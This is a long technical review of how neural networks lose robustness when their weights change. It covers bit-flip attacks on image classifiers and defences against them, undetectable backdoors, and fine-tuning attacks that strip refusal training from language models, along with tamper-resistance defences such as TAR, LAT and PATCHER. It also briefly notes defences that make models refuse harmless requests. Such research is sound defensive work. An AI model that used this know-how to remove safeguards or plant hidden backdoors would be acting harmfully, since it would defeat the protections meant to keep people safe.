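Two further theorems show that in a deep enough network with layers of equal width, small weight changes can make a measure of robustness arbitrarily low without reducing accuracy. The theorems assume that each layer keeps a minimum influence on the scores as more layers are added, and that there is a limit on how steeply the scores change with the input. The version covering many images also assumes that the activations in each layer lie in a low-dimensional subspace. The measure is based on slope, so a low value does not by itself prove that adversarial examples exist within a given pixel budget. Yu and colleagues say that the theorem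 does not yet cover the closely related measure in their experiments.

Those experiments agree with the theory about depth but not about width. With weight changes of up to 4%, robust accuracy fell from 45% to 30% in the original VGG19 and from 44% to 19% in a version with 32 extra layers. The deeper network also lost more clean accuracy, five points instead of three. Making VGG19 up to 2.5 times wider had little effect on robustness, and robust accuracy after the attack stayed between 29% and 31%. Yu and colleagues suggest that much of the added width is redundant. The theorems are best read as showing that accuracy on ordinary images does not determine robustness, while the experiments show how much robustness a real network can lose.

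### Losing the protection without an attacker

A network's owner can also remove its robustness by training it further. In *Improving Generalization of Adversarial Training via Robust Critical Fine-Tuning*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2023) continued training an adversarially trained ResNet-18 on ordinary CIFAR-10 images, changing the weights of one layer at a time. Clean accuracy rose whichever layer they changed, but they preserved robust accuracy only when they changed the layer they had identified as least important to robustness.

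To find that layer, they measured how much the loss on altered images could rise when a layer's weight vector moved by up to 10% of its length. The rise varied widely between layers and was negligible for some. They then trained the least important layer further and chose the best point between its old and new weights, which raised clean accuracy by about 1.5% without reducing robust accuracy. Small steps in that layer increased robust accuracy by about 0.3%.

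Some fairly large weight changes do not remove input robustness, which limits the claim that weight changes remove it. But to save time, Zhu and colleagues kept the altered images fixed while they searched for harmful weight changes. Images altered specifically for the changed weights could do more harm, so the researchers' measure may overstate how safe a layer is. They also changed one layer at a time, and a layer that tolerates change by itself might not when other layers change too.

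### What a defender would have to test

An owner who wants to know whether a network is still robust has to attack it again with adversarial examples made for its current weights. The network may resist examples made for its old weights and still fail on others. The test also has to use the copy in working memory, not the file on disk.

A test on 100 images would detect the largest losses of robustness. The original ResNet56 would resist the standard attack on about 49 of them, and the version with 10% weight changes would resist it on about one. More thorough evaluation takes more computation because the standard set of attacks runs the network many times on each image. *Efficient Robustness Evaluation via Constraint Relaxation* describes an alternative that needs, on average, 1/38 as many ordinary runs of the network and 1/16 as many gradient computations.

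Average accuracy can hide damage to one class. In another of Yu and colleagues' experiments, weight changes of up to 10% reduced VGG19's accuracy on a single class to 1%, while the other nine classes kept a clean accuracy of 80% and a robust accuracy of 45%. Testing each class separately would reveal this. A change that affects robustness on only one image is much harder to find unless the test includes that image.

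Ordinary accuracy tests can still reveal some of these changes. A network with fixed weights gives essentially the same answers each time it sees the same images, so an owner who has kept its earlier answers can look for any difference. On the 10,000 MNIST test images, LeNet-3's fall in accuracy from 99.12% to 98.44% means 156 errors instead of 88. Users who see only a few answers are unlikely to notice Ghavami and colleagues' attack, but an owner who repeats a fixed test can detect it. Only a change that leaves every answer to an ordinary image the same, like the one in Yu and colleagues' theorems, would pass that test.

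Testing robustness also has a theoretical limit. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) consider a dishonest trainer instead of someone who changes the weights later. If a training method produces perfectly robust classifiers and the trainer can plant an undetectable backdoor in them, then there is a classifier that has an adversarial example for every input, but that no efficient test can distinguish from a robust one. Finding those examples requires a secret key.

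Goldwasser and colleagues show how to add such a backdoor to any existing classifier under standard cryptographic assumptions, but they prove it undetectable only to testers who are limited to submitting inputs and seeing the answers. They also construct backdoors that stay hidden from someone who can read all the weights, but only for much narrower cases, such as networks with one hidden layer and random features. In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) point out that for one of these backdoors, anyone can find adversarial examples at least as strong without the key. Honestly trained networks must then have such examples too, since searching for them would otherwise distinguish backdoored networks from honestly trained ones. That backdoor therefore does not hide a weakness in a network that would pass a robustness test.

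Bogdanov and colleagues extend the theory to deep networks, with a backdoor that no one could reliably detect from the weights, even with unlimited computing power. It requires a first layer of random weights that training leaves unchanged, and limits on how much the later layers stretch or shrink differences between inputs. The backdoor's hidden inputs are the reverse of ordinary adversarial examples, because they differ greatly from the original input but produce almost the same output. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) is about changes to an already trained classifier, and whether an efficient test with access to all the weights could tell the changed network from a clean one. These results matter most to people who receive a network and have no trusted original to compare it with.

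## Adversarial training applied to the weights themselves

One defense against parameter attacks is to adapt adversarial training by altering the weights during training instead of the images. Researchers disagree about whether this works. Rakin and colleagues tried it against their own bit-flip attack and saw no improvement. In *Random and Adversarial Bit Error Robustness* (2021), Stutz, Chandramoorthy and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 classifier that misclassified 26.22% of test images after an attacker flipped up to 320 bits, compared with more than 90% for an unprotected network under the same attack. The two results can both be right because the experiments differ in many ways.

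### A minimum and a maximum over the same weights

When the attacker changes weights, the training problem becomes

minimise over θ: the maximum over θ̂ of [ the average over (x, y) of L(θ̂, x, y) ]

where θ̂ is a set of altered weights within some budget of θ. In ordinary adversarial training the maximum is inside the average, because the attacker alters each image separately. Here it is outside, because one altered network has to handle every image.

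Tsai and colleagues doubt that this formulation makes sense, because both the trainer and the attacker change the weights. In their paper on weight changes alone, they call the direct approach "intractable and invalid in notion".

The two steps still do not cancel out, because the trainer chooses where the weights sit and the attacker can only push them a limited distance from there. The problem is therefore well defined. Suppose a network has a single weight with two good settings. At the first, the loss is 0 but rises to 1 if the weight moves by 0.1. At the second, the loss is 0.2 and rises only to 0.3 after the same move. Ordinary training would select the first setting, but training against weight changes of up to 0.1 would select the second because its worst loss is lower. Zhang, He and colleagues trained networks against small harmful weight changes, and clean accuracy rose.

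If the limit on changes to each weight is fixed, a network can become more resistant to attack just by scaling up its weights. Doubling the weights of the four-weight classifier described earlier would prevent the attack from changing its answer, even though the classifier would otherwise classify inputs as before. Quantisation removes this advantage, because the errors from bit flips grow with the weights.

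Tsai and colleagues also object that finding the worst weight change is hard even for a single image, but the same is true of image changes, and adversarial training works with an approximate search. They trained a small network on MNIST directly against changes of up to 0.01 per weight, and compared it with an ordinary network and one trained using a penalty instead of a search. The penalty combines an upper bound on how far weight changes can shrink the margin with a term that keeps the weights small. The table gives accuracy when an attacker changes the weights.

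| Largest change per weight | Ordinary training | Direct training against weight changes | Training with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 70.32% | 10% | 80.3% |
| 0.005 | 19.01% | 12% | 50.2% |
| 0.01 | 9.74% | 10% | 39.83% |
| 0.02 | 8.92% | 12% | 39.57% |

The directly trained network did no better than guessing even under the smallest changes, where the ordinary network was still right 70% of the time. This suggests that the training never produced a working classifier, so the result is weak evidence against the method. Stutz and colleagues similarly found that bit errors at the very start of training could stop a network from learning, so they introduced errors only once the loss on CIFAR-10 had fallen below 1.75. A network that gives ten classes equal probability has a loss of about 2.3, so their networks had to learn only a little before the errors began.

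The penalty worked better, but it reduced clean accuracy on harder images. On CIFAR-10, the accuracy of Tsai and colleagues' ordinary convolutional network fell from 58.73% to 13.08% when an attacker changed each weight by up to 0.001. With a penalty, accuracy fell from 51.1% to 33.9%, and with a heavier penalty it fell from 42.71% to 38.68%. The heavier penalty therefore raised accuracy under attack by about five points but lowered clean accuracy by about eight.

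### One flipped bit per batch

Rakin and colleagues trained a network to minimise two losses on each batch of images, one from the undamaged network and one from the same network with a single harmful bit flipped. They report, without giving figures, that this did not make the network more robust. They attribute this to the number of bits an attacker can choose from, about 93 million in ResNet-18, and argue that some other bits will remain vulnerable however many flips a network learns to withstand.

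Such training can cover only a small part of that space. ImageNet has 1.2 million training images, which make about 4,700 batches of 256. With one flip per batch, a hundred passes through the data would flip at most about 470,000 different bits, or 0.5% of the total.

The size of the search space cannot be the whole explanation, because adversarial training works on images even though there are far too many ways to alter an image for training to try them all. It works because resistance to some alterations carries over to others. Whether the same happens with bit flips seems to depend on how varied the flips are during training. Stutz and colleagues trained a network on one fixed pattern of errors that affected 2.5% of its bits. With that pattern it misclassified 7.41% of CIFAR-10 test images, but with new random patterns of the same density it misclassified 61.59%. Networks trained with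 new random errors throughout were resistant to patterns that had not appeared in training.

Rakin and colleagues also trained the network against only one bit flip at a time, while their attack on ResNet-18 needed 13. Adversarial training on images normally uses the same perturbation budget in training and testing, so their experiment was not a close equivalent of it.

### Binary weights and the targeted attack

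He, Rakin and colleagues concluded, according to Stutz and colleagues, that training on chosen bit errors was not a promising defence. The 2020 paper *Defending and Harnessing the Bit-Flip Based Adversarial Weight Attack* instead proposed binary weights and a milder version called piece-wise clustering, which groups the weights without making them strictly binary.

A binary weight takes one of two values, such as +0.1 or −0.1, so a single bit can store it. Flipping that bit reverses the sign but leaves the size unchanged, but in an 8-bit network, a flip can turn a weight near zero into one of the largest in its layer. Binary weights prevent this most damaging kind of flip, and the network learns to work with them during training.

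With the defence, the attack needed 19.3 times as many bit flips to push CIFAR-10 accuracy below 11% on ResNet-20, and 480.1 times as many on VGG-11. This difference suggests that the apparent benefit depends heavily on the architecture.

These figures come from an attack designed to raise the loss without targeting a particular wrong answer. *T-BFA* (Rakin, He and colleagues, 2020) tested the same defences with an attack that targets a chosen class. One version makes the network put every image into that class, and a second does this only to images from one original class. A third does the same as the second but also tries to keep the network accurate on all other images. In an ImageNet experiment, 27 bit flips made ResNet-18 label every test image of a hen as a goose, while overall accuracy fell from about 69% to 59%.

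The next table gives the average number of flips on CIFAR-10. In the third version, 97.8% to 99.2% of the targeted images ended up in the chosen class, and in the other two versions all of them did.

| Network | Clean accuracy | All images to one class | One class to another | One class to another, keeping other answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit weights | 91.9% | 5.2 | 4.4 | 3.6 |
| 8-bit weights, clustered | 91.29% | 5.6 | 3.0 | 8.6 |
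| Binary weights | 88.24% | 35.5 | 17 | 16 |

In summary, Rakin and colleagues report that an attacker needs about twice as many flips with clustering and five times as many with binary weights. This overstates the benefit of clustering against two of the three versions of the attack. Clustering more than doubled the number of flips needed for the third version, but barely changed it for the first and lowered it for the second. Binary weights increased the number for all three, by factors of 3.9 to 6.8, but reduced clean accuracy by 3.7 points.

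The change of attack explains much of the difference from He and colleagues' results. On an ordinary 8-bit ResNet-20, the earlier attack needed 28 bit flips to reduce accuracy to about 10%, while an attack that sends every image to one class needed only four. The 19-fold gain for ResNet-20 therefore partly reflected the earlier attack's inefficiency, especially against binary weights.

Stutz and colleagues call the binary defence "ineffective" because the number of flips needed to break it fell from 541 to 35. Rakin and colleagues call it an improvement, but not a significant enough one. Both judgements are reasonable, since binary weights made this attack almost seven times harder, but 36 flips were still enough in every case. Memory attacks on real computers have caused about that many flips, so a defender would still need run-time checks.

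Very coarse weights also seem to help, even when they aren't binary. In another test, an attacker needed 6.0 bit flips to make a network with 8-bit weights assign every image to one class, 4.4 with 4-bit weights and 37.6 with 2-bit weights. The 2-bit network's clean accuracy was 90.3%, about two points higher than the binary network's. Rakin and colleagues' first study had found no benefit from using fewer bits, but it didn't test weights below four bits.

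The later Robust and Accurate Binary Neural Network (RA-BNN) makes the activations binary as well as the weights, and widens the layers to recover the accuracy this loses. After 5,000 bit flips, its ImageNet accuracy fell from 60.9% to 37.1%, while that of a network with only binary weights fell from 51.9% to 4.3%. RA-BNN's accuracy before the attack was still low compared with the 69.5% of the 8-bit ResNet-18 in Rakin and colleagues' first study.

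### Four layers of protection

Stutz and colleagues partly wanted to save energy. Memory chips use less power at low voltage but then make random errors, so a network that tolerates those errors can run on less energy. They combined adversarial training with other methods, adding protection in stages to a CIFAR-10 network with about 5.5 million 8-bit weights.

The first stage uses a number format that stores each layer's weights as unsigned integers scaled to that layer's own range, and rounds each weight to the nearest step instead of truncating it. When random errors flipped 0.5% of the bits, or about 220,000, this format cut the test error to 11.28%, from 24.76% with a common format. Without bit errors, the two networks were almost equally accurate.

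The second stage is weight clipping, which keeps every weight between −0.05 and 0.05 during training. Stutz and colleagues attribute its benefit to redundancy rather than to the smaller weights themselves, because the errors from bit flips shrink in proportion to the weights. Training rewards a network for confident answers, which require large differences between class scores. If no single weight can be large, many weights have to contribute to each score, so errors in a few of them affect it less.

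They tested this explanation by training a network with weights clipped at 0.15 to be less confident, lowering the target probability for the correct class from 1 to 0.9. With random errors in 1% of the bits, this change raised test error from 13.08% to 29.40%. The result supports the explanation, since clipping protected the network much less when it had less reason to spread its answers across its weights.

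The third stage adds random bit errors during training. For each batch, the training program computes the loss once with clean weights and once with damaged ones, then uses both results to update the clean weights. The fourth stage replaces the random errors with adversarially chosen ones, making it the direct counterpart of adversarial training on images. On CIFAR-10, training used up to 160 chosen bit flips at a time, at most one per weight.

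Stutz and colleagues attacked each network 80 times with different settings and kept the worst outcome. Some of these attacks tried to make the network predict a chosen class. The table gives the share of CIFAR-10 test images that each network misclassified.

| Protection | No flips | 160 flips | 320 flips | 480 flips | 640 flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number format only | 4.89% | 91.18% | 91.18% | 91.18% | 91.18% |
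| Format and clipping | 5.34% | 20.48% | 60.76% | 79.12% | 83.93% |
| Format, clipping and random errors | 5.42% | 14.66% | 33.86% | 54.24% | 80.36% |
| Format, clipping and chosen errors | 5.54% | 15.20% | 26.22% | 55.06% | 77.43% |

The number format helped greatly against random bit errors but gave no visible protection against adversarially chosen ones. At 320 flips, clipping lowered the error rate by 30 points, and training with random bit errors lowered it by another 27. Training with chosen errors instead of random ones lowered it by less than eight points more, and gave slightly worse results at 160 and 480 flips. On CIFAR-10, choosing the training errors adversarially therefore contributed least to the main result.

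Protection reduced clean accuracy only slightly. The fully protected network misclassified 0.65 percentage points more of the undamaged test set than the network that used only the number format. Elsewhere, Stutz and colleagues list a clean error of 4.32% for that format, which would make the increase 1.2 points. Both figures are well below the loss of about eight points that Mądry and colleagues saw when they trained adversarially on CIFAR-10 images.

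### Where choosing the errors mattered more

Training on chosen errors made a larger difference on two other datasets, MNIST and TinyImageNet (a reduced version of ImageNet). The figures are again shares of misclassified images.

| Protection | MNIST, no flips | MNIST, 240 flips | TinyImageNet, no flips | TinyImageNet, 160 flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number format only | 0.37% | 91.08% | 36.77% | 99.78% |
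| Format and clipping | 0.38% | 90.11% | 37.42% | 82.94% |
| Format, clipping and random errors | 0.39% | 81.16% | 42.30% | 76.74% |
| Format, clipping and chosen errors | 0.31% | 41.66% | 37.83% | 61.06% |

On MNIST, training on adversarially chosen bit errors halved the error rate compared with training on random ones. Targeting a random class in each training step lowered it further, to 31.23%. These results are the best evidence that choosing the errors adversarially can help, because clipping and training on random errors achieved little on this dataset. On TinyImageNet, the protection failed when the number of bit flips rose from 160 to 240, and even the network trained on chosen errors misclassified 97.73% of the images.

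Random errors helped surprisingly much on CIFAR-10, given that Goodfellow and colleagues got almost no protection against adversarial examples from training on images with random noise. Stutz and colleagues point to the large number of bit errors in training as the reason. Their CIFAR-10 network trained with random errors in 2% of its bits, or about 880,000 flips at a time. About 110,000 of those hit the top bit of a weight, where a flip does the most harm. The attacker could flip at most 640 bits. Random noise on images has no such advantage, because it is usually held to the same limit as the attacker's changes.

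### What differed from the earlier attempts

The most obvious difference is the number of bits flipped in each training step. Stutz and colleagues flipped up to 160 on CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet and up to 240 on MNIST, while Rakin and colleagues flipped one. Stutz and colleagues' attack was faster, which made more flips practical. They measured one to two seconds per step for the older attack, which could flip only a few bits per step, and 0.15 to 0.2 seconds for their own, regardless of how many bits it flipped.

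Every network in their comparison that trained on chosen errors also had clipped weights, while the earlier attempt did not use clipping. Clipping may have made the training possible, since it spreads a network's answers over many weights and so gives the network a realistic chance of surviving that many flips. Their results therefore do not show whether training on chosen errors would work without clipping.

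The type of normalisation also affected robustness. Many image classifiers use batch normalisation, which rescales activations using statistics from many images. Stutz and colleagues mostly used group normalisation, which computes the statistics for each image separately. They ran Rakin and colleagues' original attack on two clipped networks, one with each type. After 160 flips, the network with batch normalisation misclassified 89.48% of CIFAR-10 images, while the one with group normalisation misclassified 14.84%. Rakin and colleagues had used batch normalisation, so they may have been trying to protect an unusually fragile kind of network.

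The new training was also hard to get right. Stutz and colleagues had to limit the size of the weight updates, because the loss with chosen errors could be ten or a hundred times the loss without them. Small changes to the attack's settings could stop the training from working or leave the network less robust. On CIFAR-10, training with more than 160 bit flips did not help, apparently because the task became too difficult. On MNIST, training with 240 worked. A less careful attempt could easily have failed, so the earlier negative reports are less surprising.

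### How far the positive result goes

Binary weights seemed robust until a better attack appeared, and the same could happen with this defense. Tests by Stutz and colleagues show how misleading a weak attack can be. With 320 bit flips, their attack raised the unprotected CIFAR-10 network's error to only 8.54% when it aimed at no particular class, but to 91.18% when it targeted one. They were more careful than earlier studies because they reported the worst result from many attacks, but the true worst-case error could still be higher.

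They also compare their defence with binary weights, but the comparison needs some care because the number of flips depends on the attack. Rakin and colleagues' original attack needed an average of 2,253 flips to push the error of a network trained on random errors above 90%. The same attack needed 541 flips on the binary ResNet-20, while the stronger targeted attack needed 35. The architectures also differ, but the network trained on random errors still classified about 20% of the images correctly after 640 flips under the new attack, which suggests that it was considerably harder to break than the binary one.

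The attacker in these tests could flip only the bits of quantised weights. Stutz and colleagues quantised every weight, including those of the normalisation layers, which left fewer high-precision values for an attacker to exploit. Most deployed networks still contain such values, and a later attack by Abumandour and colleagues showed how much damage flipping a bit in one of them can do. Training against errors in 8-bit weights does not prepare a network for that attack. The tests also did not include an attacker who retrains the network, which is the case that tamper-resistant language models address.

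Another objection is that training takes a lot of computation. *The Unlikely Hero* (2024), a study of neural networks that compute with light, concludes that defences based on training, such as binary weights, usually carry "huge model re-training costs". Training on chosen errors is especially slow. Stutz and colleagues ran ten steps of their attack for each batch, which would add 1.5 to 2 seconds per batch at the speed they report. Clipping doesn't require a search for errors, and it provided much of the protection on CIFAR-10.

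### Altering weights to protect against altered images

*Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* (2020) introduced adversarial weight perturbation as an addition to ordinary adversarial training. The method changes the weights during training to make the network more robust to altered images. It does not directly address an attacker who changes the weights later.

Yu and colleagues describe it as a remedy for robust overfitting. After a certain point in adversarial training, robust accuracy on new images starts to fall even though the network keeps improving on its training images. The method counters this by solving

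minimise over θ: the maximum over ν of the average over (x, y) of [ the maximum over δ of L(θ + ν, x + δ, y) ]

where δ is the change to an image, and ν is a change to the weights whose length is at most a fixed fraction γ of the length of θ. In each step, the training program first alters the images, then looks for a weight change that raises the loss on those images. It computes the update with the changed weights and afterwards removes the change.

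On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 trained with ordinary adversarial training peaked at 52.32% robust accuracy but ended at 45.08%. With adversarial weight perturbation, it peaked at 55.54% and ended at 54.64%. Most of the improvement in final accuracy therefore came from avoiding the decline late in training.

To test whether more weight robustness would bring more input robustness, Yu and colleagues trained the same kind of network with weight changes of seven sizes, from an eighth of a reference limit to eight times that limit. Small changes raised the best robust accuracy somewhat, but large ones lowered it considerably. Their explanation is that a network has limited capacity and must give up some resistance to altered images to withstand large weight changes. They tested the networks only on altered images, so the experiment shows how the training affected input robustness but not how much it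 increased weight robustness.

This drawback could matter for defences against bit flips, which also train networks to withstand errors in their weights. Stutz and colleagues measured accuracy on ordinary images, so their results do not show how well their networks would resist adversarial examples. The errors also differ, because a bit flip changes one weight a lot, while Yu and colleagues' changes could affect all of them.

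Yu and colleagues also found that weight changes aimed at images with a low loss were enough to prevent robust overfitting, while those aimed at images with a high loss made robustness worse. They therefore proposed a variant that uses only images whose loss is below a set value. It raised the final robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 58.01%. In another series of CIFAR-10 experiments, the variant gained 4.3 points over adversarial weight perturbation under the standard step-by-step attack, but only 0.8 points under a stronger attack.

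## Language models trained to resist harmful prompts, under changes to their weights

A language model continues the text it receives, called the prompt. Developers train chat models to refuse some requests, such as those for help with a crime. A prompt that gets the model to answer anyway is called a jailbreak, and it is the closest counterpart of an adversarial example. An attack on the parameters is usually fine-tuning, or further training, by someone who has the weights.

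A single bit flip can reduce a language model's accuracy to zero, but an attacker who wants the model's help with harmful requests needs it to stay capable. Removing refusals is more like the attacks that removed an image classifier's robustness to adversarial inputs without reducing its accuracy on clean ones. Researchers have reported bit flips that undo refusal training, but most of the evidence that refusals can be removed comes from fine-tuning.

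### Adversarial training on prompts and activations

The most direct equivalent of adversarial training searches for prompts that draw out harmful answers, then trains the model to refuse them. This search is slow because prompts consist of separate words and word fragments, which cannot shift by small amounts as pixel values can. Latent adversarial training (LAT) avoids the problem by altering the model's internal activations instead:

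minimise over θ: the average over prompts x of [ the maximum over δ of L(g(h(x) + δ), y) ]

Here h is the part of the network before the altered layer, g is the part after it, δ is the limited change to the activations, and y is the safe answer. The weights θ determine both h and g. LAT keeps θ fixed while searching for δ, so, like adversarial training on images, it gives no general guarantee against weight changes.

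Adversarial training that perturbs a layer's activations covers a few changes to the network's parameters. Adding the same perturbation δ to the activations for every prompt has the same effect as adding a constant to the layer's output, which is a parameter change. However, fine-tuning can change every weight in every layer.

### Eight defences against prompts and fine-tuning

Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested both kinds of resistance on the same models in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*. They applied eight methods of unlearning, which is training meant to remove particular knowledge, to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a chat model with 8 billion parameters. The target was knowledge related to biological weapons, measured with WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test on which guessing gives 25%. They saved eight versions from each method and added one model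 released by other researchers, for a total of 65.

Each model faced five prompt attacks and six "tampering" attacks. Two of the tampering attacks altered the model's activations while it ran, and the other four changed its weights by removing some or by fine-tuning.

Two of the eight methods count as adversarial training because they train against a simulated attacker. One combines latent adversarial training (LAT) with random misdirection, which scrambles the model's activations on hazardous text. The other, Tamper Attack Resistance (TAR), simulates fine-tuning and so trains against weight changes. The other six methods use a fixed collection of hazardous text and don't search for a worst case. One of these, rerouting (also called circuit breaking), trains the model to process hazardous text in a way unrelated to how it did before.

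The table shows WMDP-Bio accuracy for the best version from each of six of the methods. The last column rates the quality of the model's written answers from 0 to 1.

| Training | Before attack | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack | Answer quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 70% | 75% | 71% | 0.78 |
| Misdirection | 26% | 34% | 57% | 0.68 |
| Misdirection with LAT | 32% | 39% | 64% | 0.71 |
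| Rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% | 0.76 |
| Noise in activations (RepNoise) | 29% | 30% | 65% | 0.71 |
| Imitating an ignorant model | 24% | 38% | 71% | 0.76 |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% | 0.12 |

The contrast is clearest for rerouting, where the best prompt attack raised accuracy by two points and the best tampering attack raised it by 40, almost back to the original level. But rerouting is not adversarial training, so the fairest way to see what adversarial training added is to compare misdirection with and without LAT. Prompts raised accuracy by seven points with LAT and eight without it, while tampering raised it by 32 points with LAT and 31 without it. LAT made almost no difference to resistance against either kind of attack in this comparison, so the results cannot show whether better resistance to prompts also brings better resistance to tampering.

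TAR held up best against tampering, but the model gave poor answers and struggled with basic fluency. Its low accuracy after the attacks may therefore partly reflect general damage to the model rather than resistance to tampering.

Fine-tuning recovered more than 30 percentage points of accuracy against every method that had kept the model useful, and a single training step recovered over 25 points against six of the eight. Che and colleagues say that all the fine-tuning attacks took at most 16 steps, but their list of settings includes some with 25 or 50.

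### Evidence that the two kinds of resistance are related

Che and colleagues also found that, on 64 of the 65 models, the more successful of two kinds of harmful fine-tuning restored at least as much knowledge as the best of five prompt attacks. The UK AI Security Institute then tried a private prompt attack that most of the researchers had not seen, and fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60 models. An evaluator could therefore use fine-tuning to get a cautious estimate of how badly a model might fail against an unknown prompt attack.

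Models that were more vulnerable to activation attacks, the removal of weights or fine-tuning on harmless text also tended to be more vulnerable to prompt attacks. Adding tampering results to a statistical model with four predictors raised the correlation between its forecasts and the actual results of the worst prompt attack from 0.77 to 0.83.

These results are good evidence that resistance to prompts and resistance to weight changes have something in common, but they do not show that resistance to prompts protects the weights. If fine-tuning attacks nearly always succeed at least as well as prompts, a model that withstands fine-tuning will probably withstand prompts, but a model that withstands prompts may still fail under fine-tuning, as a model trained with rerouting did.

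A correlation also doesn't measure the average level of damage. Suppose prompts restore 2, 8 and 14 points of accuracy in three models, and fine-tuning restores 32, 38 and 44. The correlation is perfect because fine-tuning restores exactly 30 points more than prompts in each model. Yet fine-tuning defeats all three defences, including the one that prompts barely affected.

The choice of models may explain some of the correlation. Versions saved early in unlearning had lost little knowledge, so neither prompts nor weight changes could restore much. Che and colleagues reduced this problem by counting models more heavily if they had unlearned more successfully. All 65 models also came from the same original model, and most were successive versions from a few training runs, so they provide much less independent evidence than 65 unrelated models would.

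Harmful fine-tuning also differed somewhat from the other attacks. Success rates for different prompt attacks correlated with each other at 0.78 to 0.97, while those for tampering attacks generally correlated more weakly, both with prompt attacks and with each other. This suggests that tampering attacks exploit partly different weaknesses.

Che and colleagues repeated the comparison on nine released versions of one Llama model, eight of them trained to refuse harmful requests, including one with LAT and one with TAR. Tampering succeeded against all eight. They found no clear correlation between the success of tampering and that of the five prompt attacks, though the sample was small. The success of tampering did correlate with that of Cascade, a commercial multi-turn attack, but was generally no higher. The success of fine-tuning is therefore not a reliable upper limit on the success of every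 prompt attack.

### Refusals under a wider range of attacks

In *TamperBench*, a larger comparison, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested 21 models with released weights against nine attacks, eight of which fine-tuned the model. They tried up to 40 settings for each attack and counted only results that lowered general ability by no more than 10%. This limit matters because a badly damaged model may agree to harmful requests without being able to help.

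Each answer to a harmful request received a score from 0 for a refusal to 1 for a specific and convincing answer. All 21 models scored above 0.74 under the worst attack on each. They included five defended versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Three of the defences, LAT, TAR and ReFAT, train the model against a simulated attacker, and ReFAT does this by simulating the removal of refusals. The undefended model scored 0.88 under its worst attack. TAR lowered this by 0.12, but before any attack the TAR model scored only about 0.18 on a test of general knowledge, compared with 0.45 for the undefended model.

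In a smaller set of tests, larger models were no safer. Under one kind of harmful fine-tuning, the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 scored 0.93 and the 8-billion-parameter version scored 0.83, where a higher score means a less safe model.

*HARC* (2026) measures how much fine-tuning a refusal defence can withstand. Its method strengthens the connection between a model's internal representation of harm and its tendency to refuse. After about 160 harmful training examples, the protected Llama-3.1-8B was as easy to jailbreak as the baseline, much like a model with ordinary safety training. Circuit breaking gave partial protection until about 400 examples. A third method appeared to last the whole test only because the model refused nearly all requests, including harmless ones.

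The proposed explanation for this difference is that HARC alters a small part of the model's activations, which preserves its other abilities but leaves an attacker less to undo. If this is right, precise defences may be easier to remove than crude ones, which would help explain why the most durable defences in these comparisons tend to make models less useful.

### Training against simulated fine-tuning

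Some defences include weight changes in training. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) introduced TAR, which repeatedly simulates a fine-tuning attack and adjusts the weights so that the safeguard still works afterwards. Tests with 26 simulated attackers showed resistance to attacks of hundreds of steps.

Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) retested TAR and RepNoise in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. They describe broader claims for TAR, covering up to 5,000 fine-tuning steps and 28 attackers, probably from another version of the TAR paper. They reran three of the original attacks on a released TAR model, five times each, letting the randomness vary between runs. In the original tests, two of these attacks failed completely and the third raised WMDP-Bio accuracy only to about 45%. In the new tests, the best run of each attack exceeded 60%,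 close to the model's accuracy before unlearning.

RepNoise had a similar problem. In its developers' tests, the model still refused over 90% of harmful questions after training on up to 10,000 harmful examples. When Qi and colleagues repeated the tests with random variation, the worst runs at two of the three settings left the model almost as harmful as an undefended one. The original results fell within the range Qi and colleagues observed, so the developers had measured correctly but had not seen how much the results could vary.

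Qi and colleagues also criticise the use of the mean over 28 simulated attackers as TAR's main result. Twenty of those attackers were variants of fine-tuning on the same data. A real attacker can try several settings and keep whichever works best, so the defence's worst result matters more than its mean.

An early TAR model was also vulnerable to changes in the prompt. Its WMDP-Bio accuracy was near 25% in the standard test but above 45% when Qi and colleagues slightly changed the question format. Knowledge could therefore still be retrieved with an ordinary prompt after training against weight changes. A later version fixed this but too often declined to answer harmless biology questions.

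Chance still affects newer comparisons. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) compares RepNoise with a new method, BECON, using three random starting points. In one fine-tuning test, RepNoise models had harmfulness scores of 15.7, 44.4 and 36.9, while BECON models scored between 24.6 and 27.5. The first run alone would have made RepNoise look better, but BECON did better in the other two and on average.

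### Longer simulated attacks

*Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) adapts the min-max formula to fine-tuning more directly. Its method, PATCHER, first fine-tunes a copy of the model on harmful examples for 300 steps. The difference between the copy's weights and the original weights is the attack vector δ. The training program then adjusts the original weights θ to minimise

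½ · L(θ + δ) + ½ · L(θ)

where L is the loss on safe answers to harmful requests. The first term rewards weights that still give safe answers after the attack, and the second keeps the unattacked model safe. Computing a new δ for every update would be very slow, so the program uses the same one for 1,000 updates before simulating another attack. It repeats the cycle 15 times.

The main tests used a model with 1.5 billion parameters and fine-tuning attacks of 2,000 steps. The table shows the share of harmful requests that each model answered after the attack, grouped by the source of the attacker's examples.

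| Training | Same source as in training | Second source | Third source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary safety training | 56.0% | 70.4% | 76.1% |
| TAR | 91.2% | 92.1% | 97.0% |
| PATCHER | 18.2% | 37.1% | 71.4% |

PATCHER reduced the harm by two thirds when the attacker's data resembled the data used in training, but it barely reduced the harm when the attacker's data came from the third source. It also became less effective as the attacker used more examples. TAR did worse than ordinary safety training here, which is another sign that its results depend heavily on the test.

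PATCHER gave little protection when the simulated attack had only 50 steps, but it improved quickly as the number of steps rose to 300. Similarly, training on bit errors helped with many flips per batch but not with a single flip.

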